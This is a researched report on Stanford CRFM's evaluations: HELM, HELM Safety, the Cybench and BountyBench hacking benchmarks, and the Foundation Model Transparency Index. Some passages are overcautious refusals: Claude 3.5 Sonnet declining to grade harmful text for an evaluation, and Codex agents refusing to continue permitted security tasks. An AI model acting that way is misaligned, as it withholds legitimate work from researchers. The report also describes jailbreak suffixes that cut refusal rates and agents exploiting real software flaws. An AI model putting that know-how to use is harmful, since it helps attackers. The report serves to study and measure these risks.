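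More accurate models were generally also more robust and fairer, but with some bad exceptions. On questions about stories, altered inputs cut the Microsoft and Nvidia model's accuracy from 72.6% to 38.9%. On CivilComments, one of the datasets in WILDS, Meta's OPT was close to guessing with unaltered text, scoring 51.3% on comments that mentioned Black people and 50.8% on those that mentioned white people. When the software altered the text, these scores fell to 8.8% and 24.3%, a gap that ordinary accuracy had not shown.

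Some questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, don't contain enough information to answer, and the correct response is that the answer is unknown. The three most accurate models were the only ones whose mistakes on these questions leaned towards common prejudices. Accuracy had no consistent relationship with calibration. More accurate models were better calibrated on a test of elementary science but worse on HellaSwag.

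Scores were extremely sensitive to how the software put multiple-choice questions into prompts. OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when the software presented each answer separately, and 30.2%, barely better than chance, when it presented all the answers together, as in an exam. The better format also differed between models.

### The later versions

The original HELM was expensive and slow to run, so Liang and colleagues released HELM Lite in December 2023 as a cheaper replacement. They ran each test once instead of three times, dropped information retrieval, and added tests of law, medicine and translation.

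The group also dropped robustness, fairness and calibration. The robustness and fairness scores had closely followed accuracy, so they added little to the ranking. Dropping them was a reasonable way to save money, but a hospital choosing a model would still want to know that typing errors might halve its accuracy. The group could no longer measure calibration because many companies had stopped letting outsiders see the probabilities behind a model's answers. "Knowing what you don't know" had been one of Liang's four topics in 2017, but by 2023 outsiders could not use HELM's method to check it on many leading models.

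Open Philanthropy made its $250,000 grant for another HELM engineer between these two releases. The money may have helped with HELM Lite or later work, but the researchers named a different funder, the programme through which companies support HAI, for at least one later version.

HELM Lite covered only capabilities, and the group handled safety separately. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, found in safety testing the same disorder that HELM had addressed in 2022. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but developers and others had used only 12 of them on the leading models. The UK's AI Safety Institute had reported results for five models without naming them. Kaiyom and colleagues ran 24 models through five existing tests:

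- HarmBench makes harmful requests, such as for an email that tricks someone into clicking a link.
- SimpleSafetyTests makes 100 blunt and obviously dangerous requests.
- Anthropic Red Team repeats people's earlier attempts to provoke a model into bad behaviour.
- BBQ asks questions that invite a prejudiced answer.
- XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

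XSTest is an important counterweight, because a model that refused everything would do very well on the first three.

Two other language models score the responses, except on BBQ. Kaiyom and colleagues had considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the safest model in their results, as a judge, but it often declined to grade harmful text. In the hardest case they tried, it gave usable grades for only 73% of the responses.

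The group also maintained a leaderboard for AIR-Bench, which takes its risk categories from government regulations and companies' own policies, so a bad result points to an existing rule. In earlier tests, researchers had often chosen the categories by their own judgement.

In March 2025, *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) replaced the general tests with five harder ones, covering knowledge, graduate-level science, following instructions, conversation and olympiad mathematics. One criterion for choosing a test was that the best models had not already mastered it. *HELM Capabilities* also replaced mean win rate with a plain average, citing both drawbacks described above.

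HELM also has many specialised versions. The software's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists versions for images, audio and medicine (MedHELM). HELM Lite's only medical test used questions from the US licensing exam, while MedHELM covers more of what doctors and hospitals do, such as writing clinical notes.

### The end of active development in 2026

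In 2022 Liang and colleagues intended HELM to be a "living benchmark" that would keep up with new models, but all versions entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers fix serious bugs when they have time and outsiders may still contribute code for notable new models, but the leaderboards will get no new results.

The last leaderboards covered models from late 2025. HELM Safety's October 2025 release included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and HELM Arabic, which Stanford CRFM (2025) published in December, included GPT-5.1. Stanford CRFM made HELM Arabic with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model came first. Anyone can check the result using the published prompts and responses, but the test is less independent because Arabic.AI helped make it.

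HELM Arabic also shows that newer models are harder to test under identical conditions. Many of them write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The group turned this off where it could and excluded models where it couldn't. The comparison is fair in one sense, but some of the models would probably have done better with reasoning on, which is how people actually use them.

### Prompts and scoring

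The most basic criticism of HELM is that one prompt can't be fair to every model. Liang and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022 and called it a fundamental challenge. They still used simple, generic prompts because they wanted developers to build models that respond well to ordinary requests.

When developers choose how to prompt the models they test, they can use different methods for different models. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes how Google compared its Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 on MMLU but used a more elaborate method for its own model. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with that method and 83.7% with the ordinary one. HELM's uniform prompts may understate what a model can do, but they prevent this kind of comparison.

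Standard tests can also measure how well a model follows formatting instructions. GPT-4 Turbo did worse than the older GPT-4 on HELM Lite because it followed instructions less closely, and models that gave the right answer in the wrong form could lose marks. The group defended this by arguing that another program may need to read the answer. By 2025 it had become more lenient. Xu and colleagues rewrote the software that extracts answers on one test after models put the correct letter in bold or added a full stop.

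Published scores for the same model still differ despite standard testing. Xu and colleagues compared results for Qwen2.5 72B on one knowledge test and found scores from 51% to 72%, with their own at 55%. They also ran the Llama and Qwen models through Together AI, the company Liang co-founded, which had compressed them using a private process. Those scores are for Together's versions, which may differ slightly from the models that Meta and Alibaba released.

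### Test questions in the training data

A model that has seen the test questions during training can score well by remembering the answers. This problem especially affects HELM because the group publishes everything, and most of HELM's datasets were already public. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models that researchers deliberately trained on the test questions from all ten HELM Lite scenarios.

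Liang and colleagues said in 2022 that they had little idea how badly leaks had affected their results. They flagged the cases that developers had disclosed, and asked developers to disclose more. They also recommended canaries, unusual strings of text that creators insert in a dataset to tell later whether a model has trained on it. Keeping the questions secret would be a stronger defence, but outsiders couldn't then check the scores, and letting them do so was much of the point of HELM. Choosing recent tests, as Xu and colleagues did, reduces the problem for a while.

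### Saturation and averages

A test is saturated when the best models all score near the top, so it can no longer separate them. Kaiyom and colleagues already saw signs of this when they released HELM Safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives the results a year later for one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. On a scale from 0 to 1, these were the extremes:

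| Test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| BBQ | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| XSTest | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The companies' scores differ much only on HarmBench, and averaging it with the other four benchmarks hides most of that difference. xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench but averaged 0.84 across the five, which looks respectable. The plain average that the group adopted doesn't depend on which models are included, but it can still hide a low score on a single benchmark.

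Stanford AIMS, a laboratory that catalogues AI tests, lists even HarmBench as saturated (*HarmBench*), along with three of the other tests (*Anthropic Red Team*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *XSTest*). The best models have saturated HarmBench, but Grok-4 has not. However, HELM's version is milder than the original because it sends each harmful request directly, while the original used 16 methods of attack to disguise the requests.

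Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models after adding strings of text to the prompts that an automatic search had found to weaken a model's refusals. Scores fell by an average of 25.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.981 to 0.879 and GPT-4 Turbo from 0.898 to 0.602. A score near 1 on the ordinary version therefore shows that a model refuses people who ask plainly, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will refuse people who try to get around its refusals.

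### Dangerous capabilities

For a funder worried about catastrophe, HELM's most serious weakness is that it contains little about what a malicious user could do with a model. HELM Safety mostly measures whether a model will help with something harmful, not whether the help would be any good. A very capable model that refuses to give instructions for a chemical weapon therefore scores higher than a weak model that gives useless ones, though the capable model might be far more dangerous if someone found a way past its refusals.

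HELM's design makes this hard to fix. Its core tests give a model some text and score the text it returns, but some of the abilities that worry safety researchers involve long series of actions on a computer. The group studied one of these abilities, carrying out cyberattacks, in separate work on AI agents.

Kaiyom and colleagues wrote that HELM Safety was "not able to designate models as safe", and that even the top models were very likely to behave unsafely in some situations. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and a Llama model agreed to write an email persuading strangers to send money, which was one of the simplest requests in the collection and clearly showed that something was wrong.

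### Who used the results

Other organisations adopted both HELM's software and its scores. In 2024, Liang's group was helping MLCommons, an industry consortium that sets standard tests for AI hardware and software, develop a safety benchmark. According to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024), the program that ran the benchmark's tests was "inspired by the HELM framework".

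FLI, which had funded Liang in 2015, used the scores themselves. It took HELM Safety and AIR-Bench as indicators for the index in which it grades AI companies on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives the second set of averages:

| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.91 | 0.74 |
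| Meta | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Alibaba | not tested | 0.79 |
| Z.ai | not tested | 0.55 |

The six companies with both scores rank in the same order on the two sets of tests, apart from a tie, which suggests that the tests are measuring something real. AIR-Bench scores differ much more between companies, so AIR-Bench is more useful for grading them.

A grade from FLI may embarrass a company, but it doesn't oblige it to do anything. The evidence of influence would be stronger if a developer had held back a model, or a government had restricted one, because of a HELM score. Neither the MLCommons benchmark nor the FLI index is an example of this. Companies did think HELM was worth supporting with credits and private access, though the prospect of good publicity could explain that.

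The gaps for Alibaba and Z.ai also show how much users of the scores depended on the group to keep testing. Since June 2026, anyone who wants HELM scores for a new model has had to run the free software themselves, pay for the queries and fix anything that has stopped working.

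## Cybersecurity tests for AI agents

HELM Safety mostly tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for tests that measure what an AI agent can do rather than whether it refuses. Through this call, Liang's group won its largest known Open Philanthropy grant, to measure how well agents can hack.

### Why the largest grant went to hacking

Open Philanthropy wanted to settle a disagreement among experts about AI agents. Some expected agents to outperform people at virtually all professional tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Existing benchmarks couldn't show who was right, since a model can answer exam questions perfectly and still be useless at a long, messy job. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks hard enough that a high score would worry a sceptic and a low score would reassure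 someone who feared an imminent catastrophe. It particularly wanted warning of agents that could replace workers in major professions, steal or destroy billions of dollars, kill thousands of people or greatly speed up technological research.

Open Philanthropy judged proposals mainly on what it called the "three Cs". Construct validity meant that the tasks should resemble work people really do. The hardest tasks also had to be consequential, which usually meant they would take an expert at least a few hours. Scores should be continuous, for example through partial credit, so that a benchmark would show progress before agents could complete whole tasks.

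These rules excluded most of what the group had done before. Open Philanthropy named MMLU, HellaSwag and HarmBench as examples of what it would not fund, and the group had used these benchmarks in HELM and HELM Safety. It also excluded tests of fairness and of resistance to attacks on a model's safeguards. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had let Liang choose his own problems, and robustness to attack was at the top of his list.

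Hacking fits the three criteria unusually well. An agent needs only a computer to do it, success is easy to check, and a very capable agent could cause losses on the scale that worried Open Philanthropy. Liang's group received $2,937,000, just below the $3 million that Open Philanthropy had stated as the top of its range. Open Philanthropy's grant pages list another $4,998,429 from the same call for cybersecurity benchmarks, awarded to New York University, the University of Maryland, the University of Illinois and a company called Straumli. Together the five awards make up nearly a third of the $25 million that Open Philanthropy gave out. The size of Liang's grant therefore reflects Open Philanthropy's interest in hacking at least as much as its opinion of his group.

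### How Cybench works

The group published its benchmark in August 2024, and *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes how they built it. Andy Zhang, a Stanford student of law and computer science, had the idea and wrote the first version of the software, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. Liang supervised the project with Daniel Ho, a law professor, and Dan Boneh, whose computer security group had received its own gift from Open Philanthropy.

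Cybench contains 40 tasks from four professional "capture the flag" competitions. In these contests, teams look for weaknesses in deliberately flawed programs and prove they succeeded by retrieving a secret string, the flag. Sixteen of the tasks involve cryptography and eight involve websites. The rest include taking apart unfamiliar software and recovering hidden data. Earlier public collections used contests for high school and university students.

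The agent gets a short description and some files. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses its next command, until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. In the first experiments it had 15 turns and could remember only the last three.

Zhang and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it during the competition. These times range from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. First solve time is more objective than the points that organisers of other contests assigned to tasks before anyone had attempted them. It is still an imperfect measure, because one of the contests attracted 4,493 teams and another a little over 500, and the fastest team in the larger contest would probably be quicker on the same task.

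### Scoring one task

Zhang and colleagues expected agents to fail most of the tasks, so they divided 17 of them into subtasks, which are questions that lead towards the flag. One of the 17, about a login page that requires several one-time passwords, has five questions. The first four are about where the flaw is and what kind it is, and the last asks for the flag.

In the run that Zhang and colleagues use as their example, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered every question correctly except the second. In a separate attempt without the questions, it never found the flag. The software turns these two attempts into three scores:

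| Measure | What it counts | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Finding the flag without any questions | 0 |
| Subtask-guided | Finding the flag after the other questions | 1 |
| Subtask | Share of all the questions answered correctly | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The unguided score best reflects what a real attacker would face, because the questions give the agent hints. A question about a particular file, for example, reveals that the file matters. No model identified this flaw without the questions. But GPT-4o would get the same unguided score as a model that understood nothing about the task, so the partial scores are needed to distinguish the two.

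### The first results

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, five of which they took from the top of HELM's MMLU leaderboard.

| Model | Unguided (40 tasks) | Subtask-guided (17 tasks) | Subtask (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 23.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 23.5% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 17.6% | 15.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.9% | 12.4% |
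| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 11.8% | 10.2% |

Without the questions, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Between them, the models solved 73% of the tasks that had taken 11 minutes or less. First solve time therefore strongly predicted which tasks agents would fail, even though it measures human performance.

The individual scores are imprecise. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved two of the 17 divided tasks without the questions but none with them, although the questions are meant to help. It had fewer turns per question than for a whole task, and chance probably played a part too. All the scores are also closer to a minimum than to a measure of what the models could do, because the agent had only 15 turns and a very short memory, while a human team had hours and could take notes.

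### Cybench, BountyBench and the date of the grant

Zhang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for funding Cybench, but the dates make it unlikely that the grant led to the project. Open Philanthropy made the award in July 2024, a month before the group published. The reference list shows that the team was already consulting records of the competitions in June. Preparing 40 tasks, writing questions for 17 of them and testing seven models would be very hard to do in a few weeks, even with 27 people, so most of the work almost certainly came before the award. The money may have paid for the last experiments or for upkeep afterwards. The group could have applied at any time from November 2023, so it may also have begun early because it expected to be funded.

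The grant is much more likely to have made a difference to *BountyBench*, which the group published in May 2025, ten months after the award. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) also thank Open Philanthropy, and they describe work that takes a lot of paid time, with up to tens of hours spent adding a single system or task by hand.

### Putting prices on flaws

BountyBench uses 25 real open-source systems instead of competition puzzles. Many organisations pay a bug bounty to outsiders who report a security flaw. Zhang and colleagues collected 40 flaws for which organisations had paid between $10 and $30,485, rebuilt the affected systems and made three tasks from each flaw:

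- Detect: find a flaw with no hint about what or where it is, and demonstrate it
- Exploit: demonstrate a particular flaw after reading a full report on it
- Patch: repair a flaw, again with details of what is wrong

Suppose a flaw lets one customer delete another's project. To score a Detect attempt, the software runs the agent's demonstration on the flawed version and on a repaired version. If it works only on the flawed version, the agent has found that flaw. An agent can also pass by causing an obvious failure, such as making the server unavailable. To score a repair, the software checks that a known demonstration no longer works and that everything else still does.

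Each of the eight agents had up to three attempts at each task. Three of the agents were commercial coding tools: Claude Code and two versions of OpenAI's Codex. The other five were models running in a simple agent based on the one from Cybench.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Codex with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
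| Simple agent, o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Simple agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Simple agent, Gemini 2.5 | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Simple agent, Claude 3.7 | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Simple agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that the eight agents together completed $69,508 worth of Patch tasks and $9,700 worth of Detect tasks. These totals count a flaw again each time another agent deals with it. The best agent at patching completed $14,422 worth of tasks and the best at detection completed $3,720 worth, so no agent can have found the flaw worth $30,485. Bounties are also a poor measure of danger, because organisations choose how much to pay for a report, and that amount need not match what an attacker could have stolen or destroyed.

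The coding tools were much better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. However, companies designed these tools for editing code, and the two Codex agents refused to continue in 14.1% and 11.2% of cases, which may have lowered their Exploit scores. Defenders may benefit less than the gap suggests, because they can only repair flaws that somebody has found, and all eight agents were bad at finding them. A repair can also pass the tests and still break something that they don't cover.

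The agents did better with more information. When Zhang and colleagues told them the general category of the flaw, the Detect total rose from $9,700 to $18,705. Testers can remove such hints as agents improve, which gives BountyBench some protection against becoming too easy.

### Who used Cybench, and how fast scores rose

According to Zhang and colleagues, Cybench was the only open-source cybersecurity benchmark in the test that US and UK government institutes ran on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. Anthropic also used it to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as described in that model's system card. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, gave Cybench a first prize in its competition for safety benchmarks.

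The government test brought Cybench closer to real decisions than HELM had been, because officials were examining a model before the public could use it. The score's effect is still unclear, and none of these accounts mentions a release being delayed or restricted because of it.

Scores rose very fast:

| Model | Release | Cybench score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.5% | Cybench's creators |
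| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 100% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | Anthropic |

The two middle scores are from TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic's are from a set of notes on its Mythos system card, *Section 3*. Anthropic left out five of the 40 tasks because of technical constraints, so some of the jump from 55% to 89% in two months may come from differences in how people ran the tests. Reports also conflict on whether Opus 4.6 succeeded on the first attempt or within 30 attempts. These details don't matter much, though, because the general trend is so steep.

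As of 2026, Cybench no longer distinguishes the leading models from one another. AI World quotes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which describes Cybench as "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". Zhang and colleagues had hoped it would stay relevant "for years to come", but it stopped being useful for comparing leading models after about 18 months. It could still show whether a smaller or older model has caught up with the leaders of early 2026. CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks based on real flaws, is now more useful to Anthropic for comparing its best models. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) reports CyberGym scores of 83% for Mythos and 67% for Opus 4.6.

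### Simulated networks

A real attack usually takes many steps, such as getting into one machine, learning what it is connected to and moving on to the next. Cybench tasks mostly test one skill at a time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated networks on which an agent must carry out a long series of steps.

Scores on these networks can be far lower. One of them, "Cooling Tower", represents the control system of an industrial site and takes seven steps to complete. Of the several models covered by Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, Opus 4.6 did best, but it completed an average of only 1.4 steps, and 0.1 with a tenth of the computing budget. The same model had scored about 100% on Cybench, so someone who relied on Cybench alone would have badly overestimated what it could do to a network of this type.

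Mythos later closed this gap by completing all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all*. The institute also estimates how long a cybersecurity task models can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a human would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. The institute could not say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

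Even these networks are easier to attack than a large company's, because they have fewer machines and no security staff watching for intruders. A model's success on all of them is strong evidence that it could attack a small, badly defended network, but weaker evidence that it could attack a well-defended one.

### Leaked answers and unrealistic tasks

Cybench shares HELM's problem with leaks, because the solutions to the competition tasks are public. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier research on another collection of contest tasks, in which Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended.

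Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions to reduce the risk that models had seen the solutions in training. In 2024, nearly all the successes came on tasks published after the model's training data ended, although the team could not say this of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This protection weakens as the tasks age, and leaked solutions may have raised scores in 2025 and 2026. Leaks are unlikely to explain most of the rise, because models also improved on the institute's networks.

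OpenAI and the UK institute had tested models on competition tasks before Cybench, but they did not publish the tasks, so nobody else could run them. Cybench was useful to governments and rival developers partly because it was open to everyone, but this openness also shortened the time it remained useful.

The group accepted the objection about realism. In *BountyBench*, Zhang and colleagues write that the "key limitation" of Cybench is that competition tasks are not real-world tasks, and they built the newer benchmark partly to address this. But BountyBench tests single pieces of software, not whole networks. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $3,390,000 for a test of attacks from beginning to end, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*. Dawn Song, who leads that project, had worked on BountyBench with Liang's group.

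### Whether the tests speed up what they measure

Developers can use a benchmark to see what to improve and whether they are succeeding, so a test of hacking could help someone build an AI agent that is better at hacking. Open Philanthropy considered this risk before it asked for proposals. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the programme, told colleagues that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. She thought the benefits of warning people and letting them tie precautions to measured abilities outweighed the harm.

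In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study*, Cotra (2023) reports that she asked 47 experienced people who worked on catastrophic AI risk whether they agreed, and 30 replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. She wanted to be sure she wasn't going ahead with something most informed colleagues would have stopped, and the survey is fairly good evidence that she wasn't. It is weaker evidence that the plan was right, since she picked the respondents and more than a third of them said they were torn or found the question complicated.

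Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the undecided. He feared that tests would give people false confidence, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once they revealed a dangerous ability. Jonathan Uesato, an AI researcher, thought that tests of dangerous abilities were safer to fund than tests of general usefulness, because they do less to advance AI as a whole. His argument favours the grant to Liang's group over some of the others. The forum post *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* (2024) criticised at least two awards from the same call for going to professors who were developing agents themselves.

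Zhang and colleagues released all of Cybench's code, including the agent. They admitted that this might speed up the development of stronger hacking agents. But they argued that security professionals already rely on free tools that search for weaknesses, that other researchers had released similar agents, and that governments needed evidence before they could regulate sensibly. They also pointed out that agents in 2024 could not do anything difficult.

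That last argument no longer holds. The others have held up better, and there is some evidence that cybersecurity benchmarks did not drive the progress. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos specifically to hack, and attributes the model's ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the abilities would probably have arrived at about the same time without Cybench, and fewer people outside the companies would have been able to measure them. Soares's objection is harder to answer, because the year and a half of rising Cybench scores that governments and developers saw is useful as a warning only if someone has decided how to respond.

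## Scoring companies on disclosure with the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outsiders can run HELM and Cybench on a finished model, but these tests can't show what a company trained the model on, which dangers its staff looked for before release, or how many people use it. In October 2023 Liang's group began grading companies on how much of this information they publish. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Two more editions of the index (FMTI) followed, in May 2024 and December 2025. Bommasani and Liang worked on all three with researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT. None of the five known Open Philanthropy grants to the group mentions the index.

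### From a question to a point

The indicators cover what goes into a model, the model itself and how people use it. The team rewrote most of them for the latest edition, in which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, divided them like this:

| Area | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| What goes into the model | 34 | Training data, pay of data workers, computing power, energy, cost |
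| The model itself | 30 | Design, abilities, risks, safeguards, release |
| Its use | 36 | Number of users, incident reports, usage rules, protection of whistleblowers |

Every indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit, so a company's score is the number of questions it answers well enough.

One indicator covers whether the developer discloses the size of the data it used to build the model. Two members of the team read the evidence separately, and each gives a 1 or a 0. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, reported "a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens", which met the indicator. In 2025 it gave no figure for its newer model and got no point. Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave figures and got one point each. The score does not depend on the size or quality of the data.

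Other indicators take more judgement to score. One is whether a company runs a public scheme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its model. OpenAI got the point because it described its scheme in detail, while Anthropic missed it because its description left out important terms.

In 2025 the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. In 2023 they agreed on 85.2%. Some of that agreement is luck, because two people who both give mostly zeros will often match. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this:

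kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between the scorers, corrected for chance, was 0.67 in 2023, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That implies they would have agreed on about 55% of the scores by chance. The scoring is therefore reasonably consistent, though a difference of a point or two between companies means little.

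The team will also generally give a company the point if it states that it does not do something, such as collect feedback from users. Since 2025, a company can also earn the point by saying that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it. This helps developers who rent their computers and can't measure how much electricity they use.

### Collecting the evidence and contesting a score

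For the first edition, the team searched for information that companies had published by 15 September 2023. The companies then had two weeks to contest their scores, but could cite only documents already public on that date. Eight of the ten contested scores, nearly nine each on average, and gained an average of 1.25 points.

For the second edition, described in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the team instead asked 19 developers to answer all 100 questions themselves, and 14 agreed. Those 14 could disclose new facts in their answers, which the team then published.

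In 2025 only seven of 23 companies agreed to write a report. The team wrote reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. It searched for information by hand and with an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so the team checked everything it found.

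Companies had much more influence on their scores in 2025 than in 2023. They received draft scores, replied within a week, and often continued the discussion by email or in meetings, where they could clarify or add to their disclosures. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points during this stage, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A final score therefore partly measures how much work a company put into responding.

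Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies declined to take part and have no score. One told the team it was not an AI developer, and another said it was too busy. Refusing is an easy way for a company to avoid a bad result, unless the team grades it anyway, as it did xAI.

The team also has ties to some of the companies. Liang consulted for Microsoft until May 2023 and co-founded Together AI, though neither company was scored in the latest edition. CRFM and its host institute have partnerships with Google and IBM, which came first in 2025. Wan and colleagues disclosed these ties and said the ties had not affected the results. The team publishes the companies' reports, so readers can check the answers behind IBM's score.

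### Results of the three editions

| Edition | Developers scored | Mean | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 |

The latest known edition is from December 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026. Because the mean score fell, Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has deteriorated. The means alone are poor evidence for this, because the team changed its methods, its list of companies and its questions between editions.

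Much of the rise in scores from 2023 to 2024 came from letting companies disclose new information in their reports, which they did for 16.6 indicators on average. The public still gained from these disclosures, which the index had prompted. But some took little effort, such as several companies' statements that they had not used human labour to create training data.

Nine companies appear in both of the later editions:

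| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |

The average score of the developers that stayed on the list after 2024 fell from 55 to 49, which accounts for about a third of the drop in the overall mean. The rest came from changes in the list, as the five developers that left had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

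The new way of collecting evidence probably explains much of the remaining six points. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The average of the other seven companies fell by only two points, from 56 to 54. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those that left that to the team averaged 25.

Wan and colleagues compared the companies that wrote reports with those that didn't on six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether a company has published its terms of use. Those that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and those that didn't averaged 3.5. The companies without reports did publish less, but the difference is much smaller than in the full index.

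The questions also became harder. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, and 55 were entirely new. A company could previously earn a point for saying its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Stanford University (2025) mentioned the change of criteria when it announced the lower scores, but a reader who sees only the two mean scores could easily miss it.

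Better evidence of decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta gave the number and type of processors used for Llama 2, but only the type for Llama 4, and it published no technical report on Llama 4. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training. IBM and Writer, however, disclosed far more than before.

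### What companies keep to themselves

Developers disclosed little about their training data in 2023 and still do. In the first edition, they earned 20% of the points for data and 17% each for data workers and computing power. In 2025, they earned 15% for the basic properties of their data, such as its size and languages, and eight of the 13 earned nothing in that category. They earned 25% for disclosing how much people use their models and for what, and 26% for computing power.

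None of the 13 companies scored in 2025 disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests they reported results on. When Liang and colleagues released HELM in 2022, they asked developers to disclose this. Twelve of the companies published results on what their models can do, but only two published enough code and prompts for others to repeat the tests.

Companies give reasons for withholding information. Anthropic answered 27 of the questions by saying the information was proprietary. Google argued that the amount of computing power behind a model, combined with details of its design and data, could help competitors copy its methods and help attackers find weaknesses. Copyright lawsuits also give companies a reason to say little about training data.

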